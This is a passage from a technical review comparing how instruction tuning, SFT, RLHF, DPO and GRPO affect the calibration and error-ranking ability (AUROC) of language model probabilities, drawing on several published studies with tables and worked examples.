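The Pythia models spread their probability almost evenly across the four options, since their entropy was close to the maximum of 1.39. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy by about a third in the smaller model and by more than half in the larger one, without improving accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) nearly tripled in the smaller pair and nearly quadrupled in the larger one.

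However, none of these four models did noticeably better than the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing. If the correct answers are lucky guesses, no score can be expected to rank them above the wrong ones, before or after tuning. These pairs therefore cannot show that tuning damaged the ranking, because the scores probably did not separate correct answers from wrong ones before tuning.

These results do suggest how tuning could make probability a worse error signal on a mixture of questions the model can and cannot answer. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues report that the base models' confidence was mostly around 0.30 to 0.35, from which a user could infer that the model was guessing. If the same model gave 0.9 to answers it knew, a threshold of 0.6 would remove most of the guesses. If tuning raised the guesses to 0.9 as well, the threshold would no longer remove them. Testing this would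 require such a mixture, and this experiment had only one difficult task.

Another of their results seems more relevant to ranking. They used KL divergence to compare each model's probabilities for a sentence with those for its paraphrases. The divergence was below 0.15 for the base models and above 1.0 for the Dolly models. A confidence score that changes with the wording of a question should be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. But part of the increase comes from the concentration of the probabilities, because nearly flat distributions cannot differ much. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, swapping the highest and lowest gives a divergence of only 0.04. If one option has 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, swapping the top option with another gives 2.86.

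The paper also counts a model called qwen-7b-base as instruction-tuned. This model was overconfident, with an accuracy of 32.8% even though most of its predictions had confidence above 95%. But it is poor evidence about tuning, because its name suggests a base model and there is no matched checkpoint to compare it with.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models make errors when they guess, but they also sometimes give wrong answers to questions they usually get right. Likelihood-based detection can miss these errors if the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They tested base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions with short answers.

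They first had to establish that a model knew an answer. They asked it each question with three worked examples and collected six replies, one using the most probable token at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If all six matched the reference answer exactly, they counted the answer as known. The base models passed this test on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of the Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions got both right and wrong replies.

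Next, they asked the known questions again under different prompts. Some prompts were ordinary requests for help, such as asking for a hand with "a question that's a bit tricky", and others told the model to be accurate. The base models now got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

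Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether six correct replies are a reliable sign of knowledge. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations for correct and wrong answers, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it was answering. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already knows them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions where all six replies were wrong. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering failed to correct most errors in both, so it cannot confirm what a model knew about any one question.

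Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer, skipping openings such as "The answer is"
- the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at that position
- semantic entropy, from ten sampled answers

For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the confident side of that threshold. Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain most of these cases, because the researchers had already discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, such as synonyms and near-matches of the correct answer.

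Many of the confident errors also recur when the prompt changes. For Mistral-Instruct on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 31% on average (errors in both sets as a share of errors in either), compared with 9% for same-sized random samples of its errors. Rewording a question will therefore not reliably expose them.

The comparison between the two Mistral models best supports the pessimistic view. About 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of Mistral-Instruct's had a probability of at least 0.9. A user who kept the threshold at 0.5 after switching to the instruct model would accept at least as large a share of the errors, and probably a much larger one. Simhi and colleagues conclude that certainty-based detection may be less effective in instruction-tuned models.

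### Whether correct answers moved up as well

However, tuning may have raised the probabilities of correct answers too. Suppose that 60% of Mistral's correct answers scored above 0.5. If 60% of Mistral-Instruct's correct answers scored above 0.9, the user could raise the threshold to 0.9 and get the same separation as before. If 80% did, errors would be easier to detect in the instruct model at that threshold, and if only 25% did, the signal would be almost gone. The figures for wrong answers fit all three cases. Plaut and colleagues argue similarly that tuning mostly changes the scale of the probabilities.

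Simhi and colleagues report the distribution of certainty among correct answers only as curves, which show the share of answers at each level of certainty. They describe the correct answers as more certain than the wrong ones at every threshold, though with a lot of overlap. If a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones lies above each threshold, AUROC must be above 0.5, which rules out the most extreme version of the pessimistic view for the cases they plotted. They do not report AUROC, so how far it was above 0.5 is unknown, and the curves alone do not show whether it fell after tuning.

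Their thresholds are more informative about ranking, because they fitted a new one for each model. If tuning only stretched or squeezed the scale, the best threshold would move along with the scores, and the same share of errors would end up above it. For the Mistral pair, the shares of errors above the threshold were:

| Certainty measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruct |
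|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

The two measures based on token probabilities don't consistently support the pessimistic view. By these measures, confident errors became slightly more common on TriviaQA, by about as much as results vary between prompts, and clearly less common on Natural Questions. So the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 seems to be at least partly a change of scale. But under semantic entropy, the share of confident errors doubled on TriviaQA and rose by more than half on Natural Questions, possibly because the instruct model's ten samples agree more often even when they are wrong.

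Comparing rankings also requires the share of correct answers that fell below the threshold, which these figures leave out. For example, a threshold that lets through 20% of errors and rejects 30% of correct answers separates the two less well than one that lets through 30% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers. The two models also had different sets of known questions and made different errors, and Simhi and colleagues used a chat-style prompt for the instruct version. The changes in the table may reflect some of these differences as well as the tuning.

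Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid confident errors by declining to answer when its certainty is low. Averaged over six models, certainty-based methods did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. The poor result on confident errors is nearly true by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their high certainty. But it shows that a method can do well overall while missing almost all errors of one kind.

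The size of that group matters to the argument, and HACK probably captures only a small part of the errors a user would meet. The three base models failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA questions and more than 60% of Natural Questions, and HACK excluded these questions from its certainty analysis. If tuned models are much less certain on questions like these, their probabilities could still be used to catch most errors. If they are as overconfident as Dolly was about causes and correlations, the case that tuning spoils probability as an error signal is much stronger.

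## The case that tuning distorts the scale and keeps the ranking

The confident errors in *HACK* show that chat models can assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Supporters of the second view accept this but argue that right answers usually get even higher probabilities. If they are correct, a user who switches from a base model to a chat model can keep using the same likelihood score and only has to change the threshold.

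### One temperature for a tuned model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, gave early evidence for this view. The paper mainly studied base models, which it found to be well calibrated. It also looked briefly at models after RLHF, whose probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this, and the same value worked on several evaluations.

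With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86, 0.95 to 0.76 and 0.80 to 0.64. If the same temperature works for several tasks, tuning probably multiplied the logits by a similar factor on all of them, which looks like a change of scale that a user can reverse.

How much this tells us about ranking depends on how far apart the corrected probabilities are. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Then 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are right, giving an AUROC of 0.74. If every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC would be 0.5. As Plaut and colleagues point out, Kadavath and colleagues studied the calibration of these probabilities, not how well they predict correctness, and tested only one series of models. A shared temperature can also reorder answers by itself when questions have more than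 two options.

### Fifteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues measured the ranking directly. They covered 14 chat models in the 2024 version of their paper and 15 in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The March 2025 revision covers 13 open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi series, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, all from 2023 and 2024. It omits OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the company's interface gave neither logits nor probabilities for them.

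The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets:

- ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage
- MMLU
- TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions
- WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence

The researchers drew 6,000 questions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 21,407. They asked each question with two prompts, neither of which included worked examples. The model always chose its most probable token, so the probability of its answer letter was the highest in the distribution. The paper calls this highest probability the maximum softmax probability.

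Calibration was poor. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers of which only about 60% were right. The ranking was often much better, as these averages over the five datasets and two prompts show:

| Chat model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 |
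| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 0.602 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models and also the lowest AUROC. It was rarely right and not very confident, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o had twice Falcon's calibration error but ranked its answers best. Across the 15 models, the correlation between calibration error and AUROC is only about −0.19, calculated from the published averages. So a chat model's overconfidence is a weak predictor of how well its probabilities rank its answers.

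The 70B versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 also show that calibration can improve a lot while the ranking hardly changes. Calibration error fell from 0.224 in version 3.0 to 0.092 in version 3.1, but AUROC rose only from 0.817 to 0.833. The two versions may differ in more than their tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

### Statistical significance and its limits

The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether these rankings were better than chance. The test uses the same count of pairs as AUROC, and its null hypothesis is that the true AUROC is 0.5. Because they ran 280 tests, they divided the usual 0.05 threshold by 280 and rounded down to 0.0001 to make false positives unlikely.

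Without the Falcon and Llama 2 models, 197 of 200 tests passed. This is strong evidence that most of these chat models have some ranking information, but a model can pass with very little. With 6,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough. At that AUROC, a user who rejected low-probability answers would hardly notice the benefit. The size of the AUROC matters more than the p-value, and Mixtral and SOLAR had AUROCs of only about 0.6.

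WinoGrande is the main exception to the pattern. Yi 34B answered 67.5% of its questions correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing, yet its AUROC was 0.492. Poor knowledge alone cannot explain the low AUROC, because a model that knew some answers and guessed the rest could have been less confident in its guesses. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the dataset's deliberately tricky questions are the cause. But Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.758 on the same dataset and GPT-4o reached 0.783, so a useful ranking is possible on this task.

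The overall results did not depend much on the prompt. The two phrasings gave similar results, and adding five worked examples lowered AUROC slightly.

### Scores from before the softmax

Plaut and colleagues also tested the maximum logit, the raw score for the answer letter before the softmax. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 20 and 18, even though the maximum logit doubles. If a model tends to produce larger logits on familiar questions, the maximum logit could carry information that the probability lacks.

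For SOLAR, the raw logit did better than the answer probability, with an AUROC of 0.655 instead of 0.597. So at least one chat model had ranking information that its answer probability did not fully reflect. But for Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC fell from 0.833 with the probability to 0.674 with the raw logit, and most of the other open models also did worse with the logit. The raw logit is therefore not a general replacement for the probability, and users of many commercial models cannot see it.

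### Declining to answer

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a user has to choose one. In a second analysis of the same answers, Plaut and colleagues let each model abstain when its score was below a threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost either 1 or 2 points. With a penalty of $c$ and a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

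$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 2 for wrong answers, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above two thirds. An overconfident model's probabilities are nearly always above that level, so the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions.

These are the results for five models with a penalty of 2, using the answer-letter probability. Scores are points per 100 questions, and the last column follows from the score and the share answered:

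| Chat model | Score without abstaining | Score with abstaining | Share answered | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | −24.4 | 10.3 | 48.0% | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 54.4% | 67.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 84.4% | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 1.3 | 4.7 | 94.2% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 97.8% | 86.6% | 87.6% |

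GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose by about 16 points, but the model left nearly half of the questions unanswered. SOLAR, which has almost the same overall accuracy but a much lower AUROC, gained about one point. Because SOLAR also abstained far less, the two gains can't be compared directly to judge how well each model ranks its answers.

Part of the improvement may come from declining most of the questions in a difficult dataset, which would raise average accuracy even if the ranking within each dataset were useless. This cannot explain all of it, because Llama 3.0 8B also improved within a single dataset. On ARC-Challenge, it declined 20.3% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was about 83.5%, up from 74.7%.

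A higher score alone proves little, because a bad model can raise its score by abstaining. Llama 2 7B went from −79.0 to −1.5 by abstaining on 98% of questions. Very small calibration sets are also risky. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.0 with 20 labelled questions and 17.7 with half of all the questions (thousands), but only 3.8 with ten.

### Medical questions and stated confidence

Users can also ask a chat model how confident it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compared these stated confidence levels with token probabilities on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination in their 2025 journal article, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They tested seven chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Phi-3 models.

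Stated confidence detected errors poorly, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Token probabilities did better in every model tested, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two models. Stated confidence was typically between 90 and 100 out of 100, although mean accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o.

Some of this gap comes from ties. If a model outputs "100" as its confidence after nearly every answer, most pairs of right and wrong answers have the same score, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Token probabilities have many more possible values, so ties are rarer.

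The results extend the second view to a field where errors can do serious harm. They also agree with Plaut and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, which had an average AUROC of 0.842 across the five general datasets. But stated confidence is a weak baseline. The comparison shows that a chat model's probabilities are a better signal than its stated confidence, but the base model's probabilities might have been better still.

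### The missing base models

Plaut and colleagues also left out base models, because many of them did not consistently produce answers in the required format despite considerable work on the prompts. They acknowledge that their experiments therefore do not determine the effect of fine-tuning. Their claim that tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it comes from comparing their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who used different models and measured something different.

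A ranking that is "not erased" could still be much worse than it was before tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's AUROC of 0.756 means it puts about 24% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. If its base model had an AUROC of 0.76 on the same questions, tuning did not harm the ranking, but if the base model had 0.90, tuning more than doubled the share of misordered pairs. In both cases the chat model would pass the Mann–Whitney test and benefit from abstaining.

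These studies show that the probabilities can still be useful after tuning. Supporting the stronger claim, that tuning keeps the ranking, requires comparing models before and after tuning.

### A single letter is the easiest case

A multiple-choice question has exactly one correct answer, identified by one token, so the score doesn't depend on length or wording. Except for small differences in format, the probability of "B" isn't split among several ways of saying B. Plaut and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for this reason and warn readers not to assume that the method works equally well on realistic queries.

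Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply gave a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC, almost the same as using the letter alone. But most replies were little more than a letter and a full stop, so this barely tests sequence probability on free text. Some models became underconfident with this score, possibly because they had added an explanation and every extra token lowered the product. The evidence is less favourable for free-text answers, where such choices are unavoidable.

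### Whether better models rank better

Plaut and colleagues infer that as chat models become more capable, their probabilities will predict correctness better even if calibration does not improve. Across the 15 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC and −0.07 with calibration error. The earlier version of the paper, which covered 14 models, reported correlations of 0.83 and −0.21.

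Within a model series, the larger model usually had the higher AUROC. This held for Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, and AUROC was also higher in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yi and Mistral were exceptions. From Yi 6B to Yi 34B, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 70.1%, but AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.638. From Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x7B, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 69.0%, but AUROC fell from 0.642 to 0.602.

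Across series, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. Three models had accuracy below 45% and three had accuracy above 78%. Among the nine in between, the correlation is about −0.23, again calculated from the published averages. Nine models over a narrow range are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. Some of the correlation at the low end is also unavoidable, because no score can distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones.

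Accuracy cannot explain the large differences in AUROC within the middle group. SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Yi 34B all answered between 67% and 70% of the questions correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had an AUROC of 0.756 and the other three were between 0.597 and 0.638. The models differ in both base model and tuning, and without the base models' scores, these results cannot show which accounts for the gap.

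## The case that the training objective decides

Supporters of the third view would attribute such gaps between equally accurate chat models to how developers tuned them. They would expect probabilities to stay informative after SFT, which penalizes a model when its probabilities don't match the data, but to become less informative after RLHF, DPO and RLVR, which favour preferred or correct responses instead.

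### Proper losses

A loss is proper if a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities. If outcomes $y$ follow a distribution $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\ell(y,v)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\ell(y,q)]\qquad\text{for every prediction }v$$

Cross-entropy is proper, and so is the Brier score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use an equivalent definition, in which every proper loss comes from a convex function $\phi$:

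$$\ell(y,v)=-\phi(v)+\langle v-y,\nabla\phi(v)\rangle$$

Here $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over outcomes replaces $y$ with $q$. The expected loss is then the negative of the height at $q$ of the tangent to $\phi$ at $v$. A tangent never rises above a convex function, so the expected loss is lowest at $v=q$, where the two touch. Setting $\phi(v)=\sum_i v_i\log v_i$ gives cross-entropy.

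A reward for correct answers is not a proper scoring rule. As in the earlier example with two words, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct.

Proper losses also encourage discrimination. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions in one half of a yes-or-no test and 50% in the other half. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question is calibrated and has a cross-entropy of 0.61. A model that distinguishes the halves and gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 is also calibrated, but has a cross-entropy of 0.51. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours the model that separates safe answers from doubtful ones, if it can learn the difference.

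### From next tokens to whole answers

Next-token training applies a proper loss to tokens, but error detection needs good probabilities for answers. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested whether calibration carries over from tokens to answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. The share of samples in the largest group is the semantic confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the largest group should be right on 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 70%.

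The researchers' explanation starts with a proof that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its cross-entropy. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Proportionally lowering the probability of every phrasing of the top answer, so that they total 60%, would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question. The researchers then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but only weaker versions of it have been proved so far.

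The adjustment may not be easy, because the model has to make it one token at a time. To change the total probability of the top answer, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and rescale. Here $\tau$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $g$ is the chance that the finished answer will fall in the top group if the model writes that token next.

If 70% of the model's answers to a question mean "Paris", lowering this to 60% requires $e^\tau=0.64$. If answers that start with "The" also mean "Paris" 70% of the time, rescaling leaves the probability of starting with "The" unchanged. The probability of starting with "Paris" falls by 14%, and that of starting with "Rome" rises by a third. To make these changes, the model must be able to estimate, before writing anything, how often it will give each answer, but it does not need to know which answer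 is correct.

The theory therefore implies that base models should be calibrated when they can predict their own answers before generating them. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. When asked for a short answer or a single sentence, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level problems, Qwen3 14B's calibration error with both kinds of answer was at most 0.03 before tuning and at least 0.5 after.

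Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, helps separate the effects of the training stages because its developers released one version after SFT and another after DPO. As the third view predicts, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. But the DPO version had also had more training, and on a different kind of data. Ruling out those explanations would require comparing it with a version given a further round of SFT on the preferred responses. The researchers measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether DPO made wrong answers harder to distinguish from right ones.

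### When a proper loss made calibration worse

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier found almost the opposite pattern in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions and responses. One was Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, and the other came from OpenAssistant, for which thousands of volunteers wrote conversations. They measured ECE on ordinary next-token prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU.

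SFT generally made calibration worse, and training on Alpaca did more harm than training on the OpenAssistant data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch but got worse in later epochs. When the researchers then applied RLHF with PPO to the Alpaca model, ECE did not rise significantly further over three epochs. This suggests that SFT, which uses a proper loss, did the damage and that RLHF added little or none.

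The third view is compatible with the SFT result, because a model minimizes a proper loss by matching its training data, which may differ from the world. A model trained three times on a few thousand similar responses can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing them while its loss on new text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often train past the point where the test loss starts to rise. Zhu and colleagues attribute Alpaca's greater harm to its lack of variety. The same explanation fits an experiment by He and colleagues, in which SFT on the answers to one narrow task made a model overconfident on unrelated exams.

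The RLHF result is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When they used LoRA for SFT, calibration changed very little from one epoch to the next, often by only about 0.001, so LoRA may also have limited the harm from RLHF. The Alpaca model was already miscalibrated before RLHF. In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B.

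### One model trained three ways

A fair comparison of objectives needs the same starting model and the same data. Xie and colleagues came close to this in 2026 by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each. The data came from seven benchmark tasks, with 5,000 examples per task:

- In four tasks, the model chooses a label: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and AG News (sorting articles by topic).
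- In the other three, it writes an answer: GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents.

For SFT, the researchers used the correct labels and, on the written tasks, correct answers the model itself had produced. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DPO used the SFT responses as the preferred ones and paired them with a random wrong label or, on the written tasks, an empty response.

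The confidence score also depended on the task. For a label, it was the label's probability divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For a written answer, the researchers used a self-check, examples of which were in the training data. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The results for written answers therefore don't show how well sequence probability detects errors.

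These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved AUROC on every task. All three methods drew on the same examples, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the objective matters. The abstract contains a stronger claim, that "GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability". Compared with the starting model, however, GRPO left AUROC essentially unchanged, and ECE fell with all three methods.

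Xie and colleagues acknowledge both points in the body of the paper and attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. Their figures support this explanation. After GRPO, ECE on each of the four label tasks was within one percentage point of the error rate. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the model got 19.8% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.189. If nearly all answers have a confidence close to 1, ECE is roughly equal to the error rate, so it falls whenever the model gets more questions right.

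DPO's lower AUROC comes mainly from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. The empty responses in the GSM8K pairs are a possible cause, since a chat model rarely writes nothing, and Ren and Sutherland found that the squeezing effect is strongest when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response. However, the TriviaQA pairs also used empty responses, and AUROC on TriviaQA without documents rose from 0.829 to 0.851. One bad result out of seven is not enough to conclude that DPO generally harms the ranking.

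### Differences among answers near certainty

Xie and colleagues also sorted the answers to each task by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. On BoolQ, the starting model's mean confidence was 0.939 in the lowest group and 1.000, to three decimals, in the other nine. Yet accuracy across those nine groups rose steadily from 64.5% to 99.7%. The order of the probabilities therefore still carried a lot of information about accuracy, but using it would require log-probabilities or more decimal places.

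On the same task, GRPO preserved most of this order, and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 99.4% across the top nine groups. After DPO, accuracy rose from 75.8% in the second group to 92.1% in the third, then stayed between 93% and 97%. DPO's ranking could still identify the riskiest answers but was little help in choosing the safest ones.

The algebra of reward training suggests why GRPO might leave the ranking intact. Take a group of two-option questions that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that its top answer is right for a share $q$ of them. The top answer earns an average reward of $q$ and the alternative earns $1-q$, a lead of $2q-1$. At the optimum of KL-regularized training, the top answer's log-odds rise by this lead divided by $\beta$. Answers that are right more often therefore gain more:

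| Share correct | Calibrated probability before | Lead in reward | Probability after, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.99996 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.917 |

The probabilities are no longer calibrated, but the reliable answer still ranks above the unreliable one, and their log-odds are further apart than before. A reward based on correctness can therefore preserve the ranking, though it is no substitute for a proper loss. Preference rewards protect the ranking less because they need not follow correctness. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both probabilities approach 1, and their difference eventually becomes too small for a computer to represent. Xie and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, low enough for this to happen at the optimum, but real training stops well before reaching the optimum.

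### What the comparison leaves open

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through GRPO as its last stage of training. More GRPO may change little because any harm had already occurred during the original training. Measuring that harm would require the AUROC of the same model before any reinforcement learning.

SFT also had an advantage over ordinary instruction tuning because it used labelled examples from the same tasks as the test questions, including examples of judging whether an answer is correct. This is close to training the model directly as an error detector. SFT on general conversations, which have no such labels, may well raise AUROC less or even lower it. The result is more relevant to using SFT as a remedy after reinforcement learning than to the first SFT stage of a chat model.

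Xie and colleagues tested the practical benefit on TriviaQA. The model first answered from memory, and the system retrieved documents only if the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to 31% for the starting model, and from 1.6% to 83.5% for the SFT model. Retrieval was much easier to control with the SFT model because its confidence varied more gradually.

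The gain in efficiency was smaller. With a threshold of 0.01, the starting model retrieved documents for 21.5% of questions and gained 7.9 points of accuracy. With a threshold of 0.2, the SFT model retrieved documents for 19.4% and gained 8.3 points. A suitable threshold recovers much of the benefit even when the scores are badly calibrated.

Changing the preference-tuning objective can also affect calibration. *CATTO* (2026) reports that its calibration-aware preference objective reduced ECE by 2.2% to 7.6% compared with DPO on data similar to the training data, without reducing accuracy.

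### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this chain-of-thought can break calibration whatever the training objective was. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. If 60% of the samples agree on the right answer and the rest are scattered, semantic confidence is only 0.6 on a question the model gets right.

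This fits their theory, because a model that has to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer before it starts. To test the explanation, they trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to give the final answer immediately, producing each answer as often as the original model does. They tested five model sizes and three answer styles on GSM8K. Where an adapter reproduced the frequencies closely, the original model was well calibrated. The adapters reproduced them least well for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was also poor in those cases. So training with a proper loss is not enough by itself to ensure good calibration.

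Reasoning before answering creates a different problem for the probability of the answer token. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was correct. They argue that the token only repeats a decision the model has already made in its reasoning. If the reasoning settles on option B, the next "B" is nearly certain even if the reasoning was wrong. A low-probability step earlier in the reasoning may reflect the model's uncertainty, but a score based on the last token will miss it.

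Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot restore calibration by reinforcing well-calibrated responses, because the model produces almost none. The usual reward would not favour such responses anyway.

Yaldiz and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using 500 training examples per task. On CommonsenseQA, SFT lowered Qwen3 4B's ECE from 0.210 to 0.088, while GRPO lowered it only to 0.170 but gave higher accuracy (81.8% against 79.1%). SFT also gave a lower ECE than GRPO (0.083 against 0.122) on XSTest, a dataset that neither method had trained on, in which the model judges whether a prompt is safe. Like Xie and colleagues, they attribute most of GRPO's improvement to accuracy.

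However, the SFT and GRPO models differed in answer format as well as training objective. The SFT models learned to answer immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. An answer that only repeats the conclusion of a chain of reasoning would have a probability near 1 under either objective, so the format may account for much of the gap in ECE. Running SFT on complete reasoning traces, or GRPO on immediate answers, would separate the effect of the format from that of the objective.

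## Base and chat checkpoints compared on the same questions

Researchers can test whether tuning explains gaps like the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR by asking a base model and the chat model built from it the same questions and comparing their AUROCs. Several of the best-known comparisons of such pairs measure something other than AUROC.

### Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF

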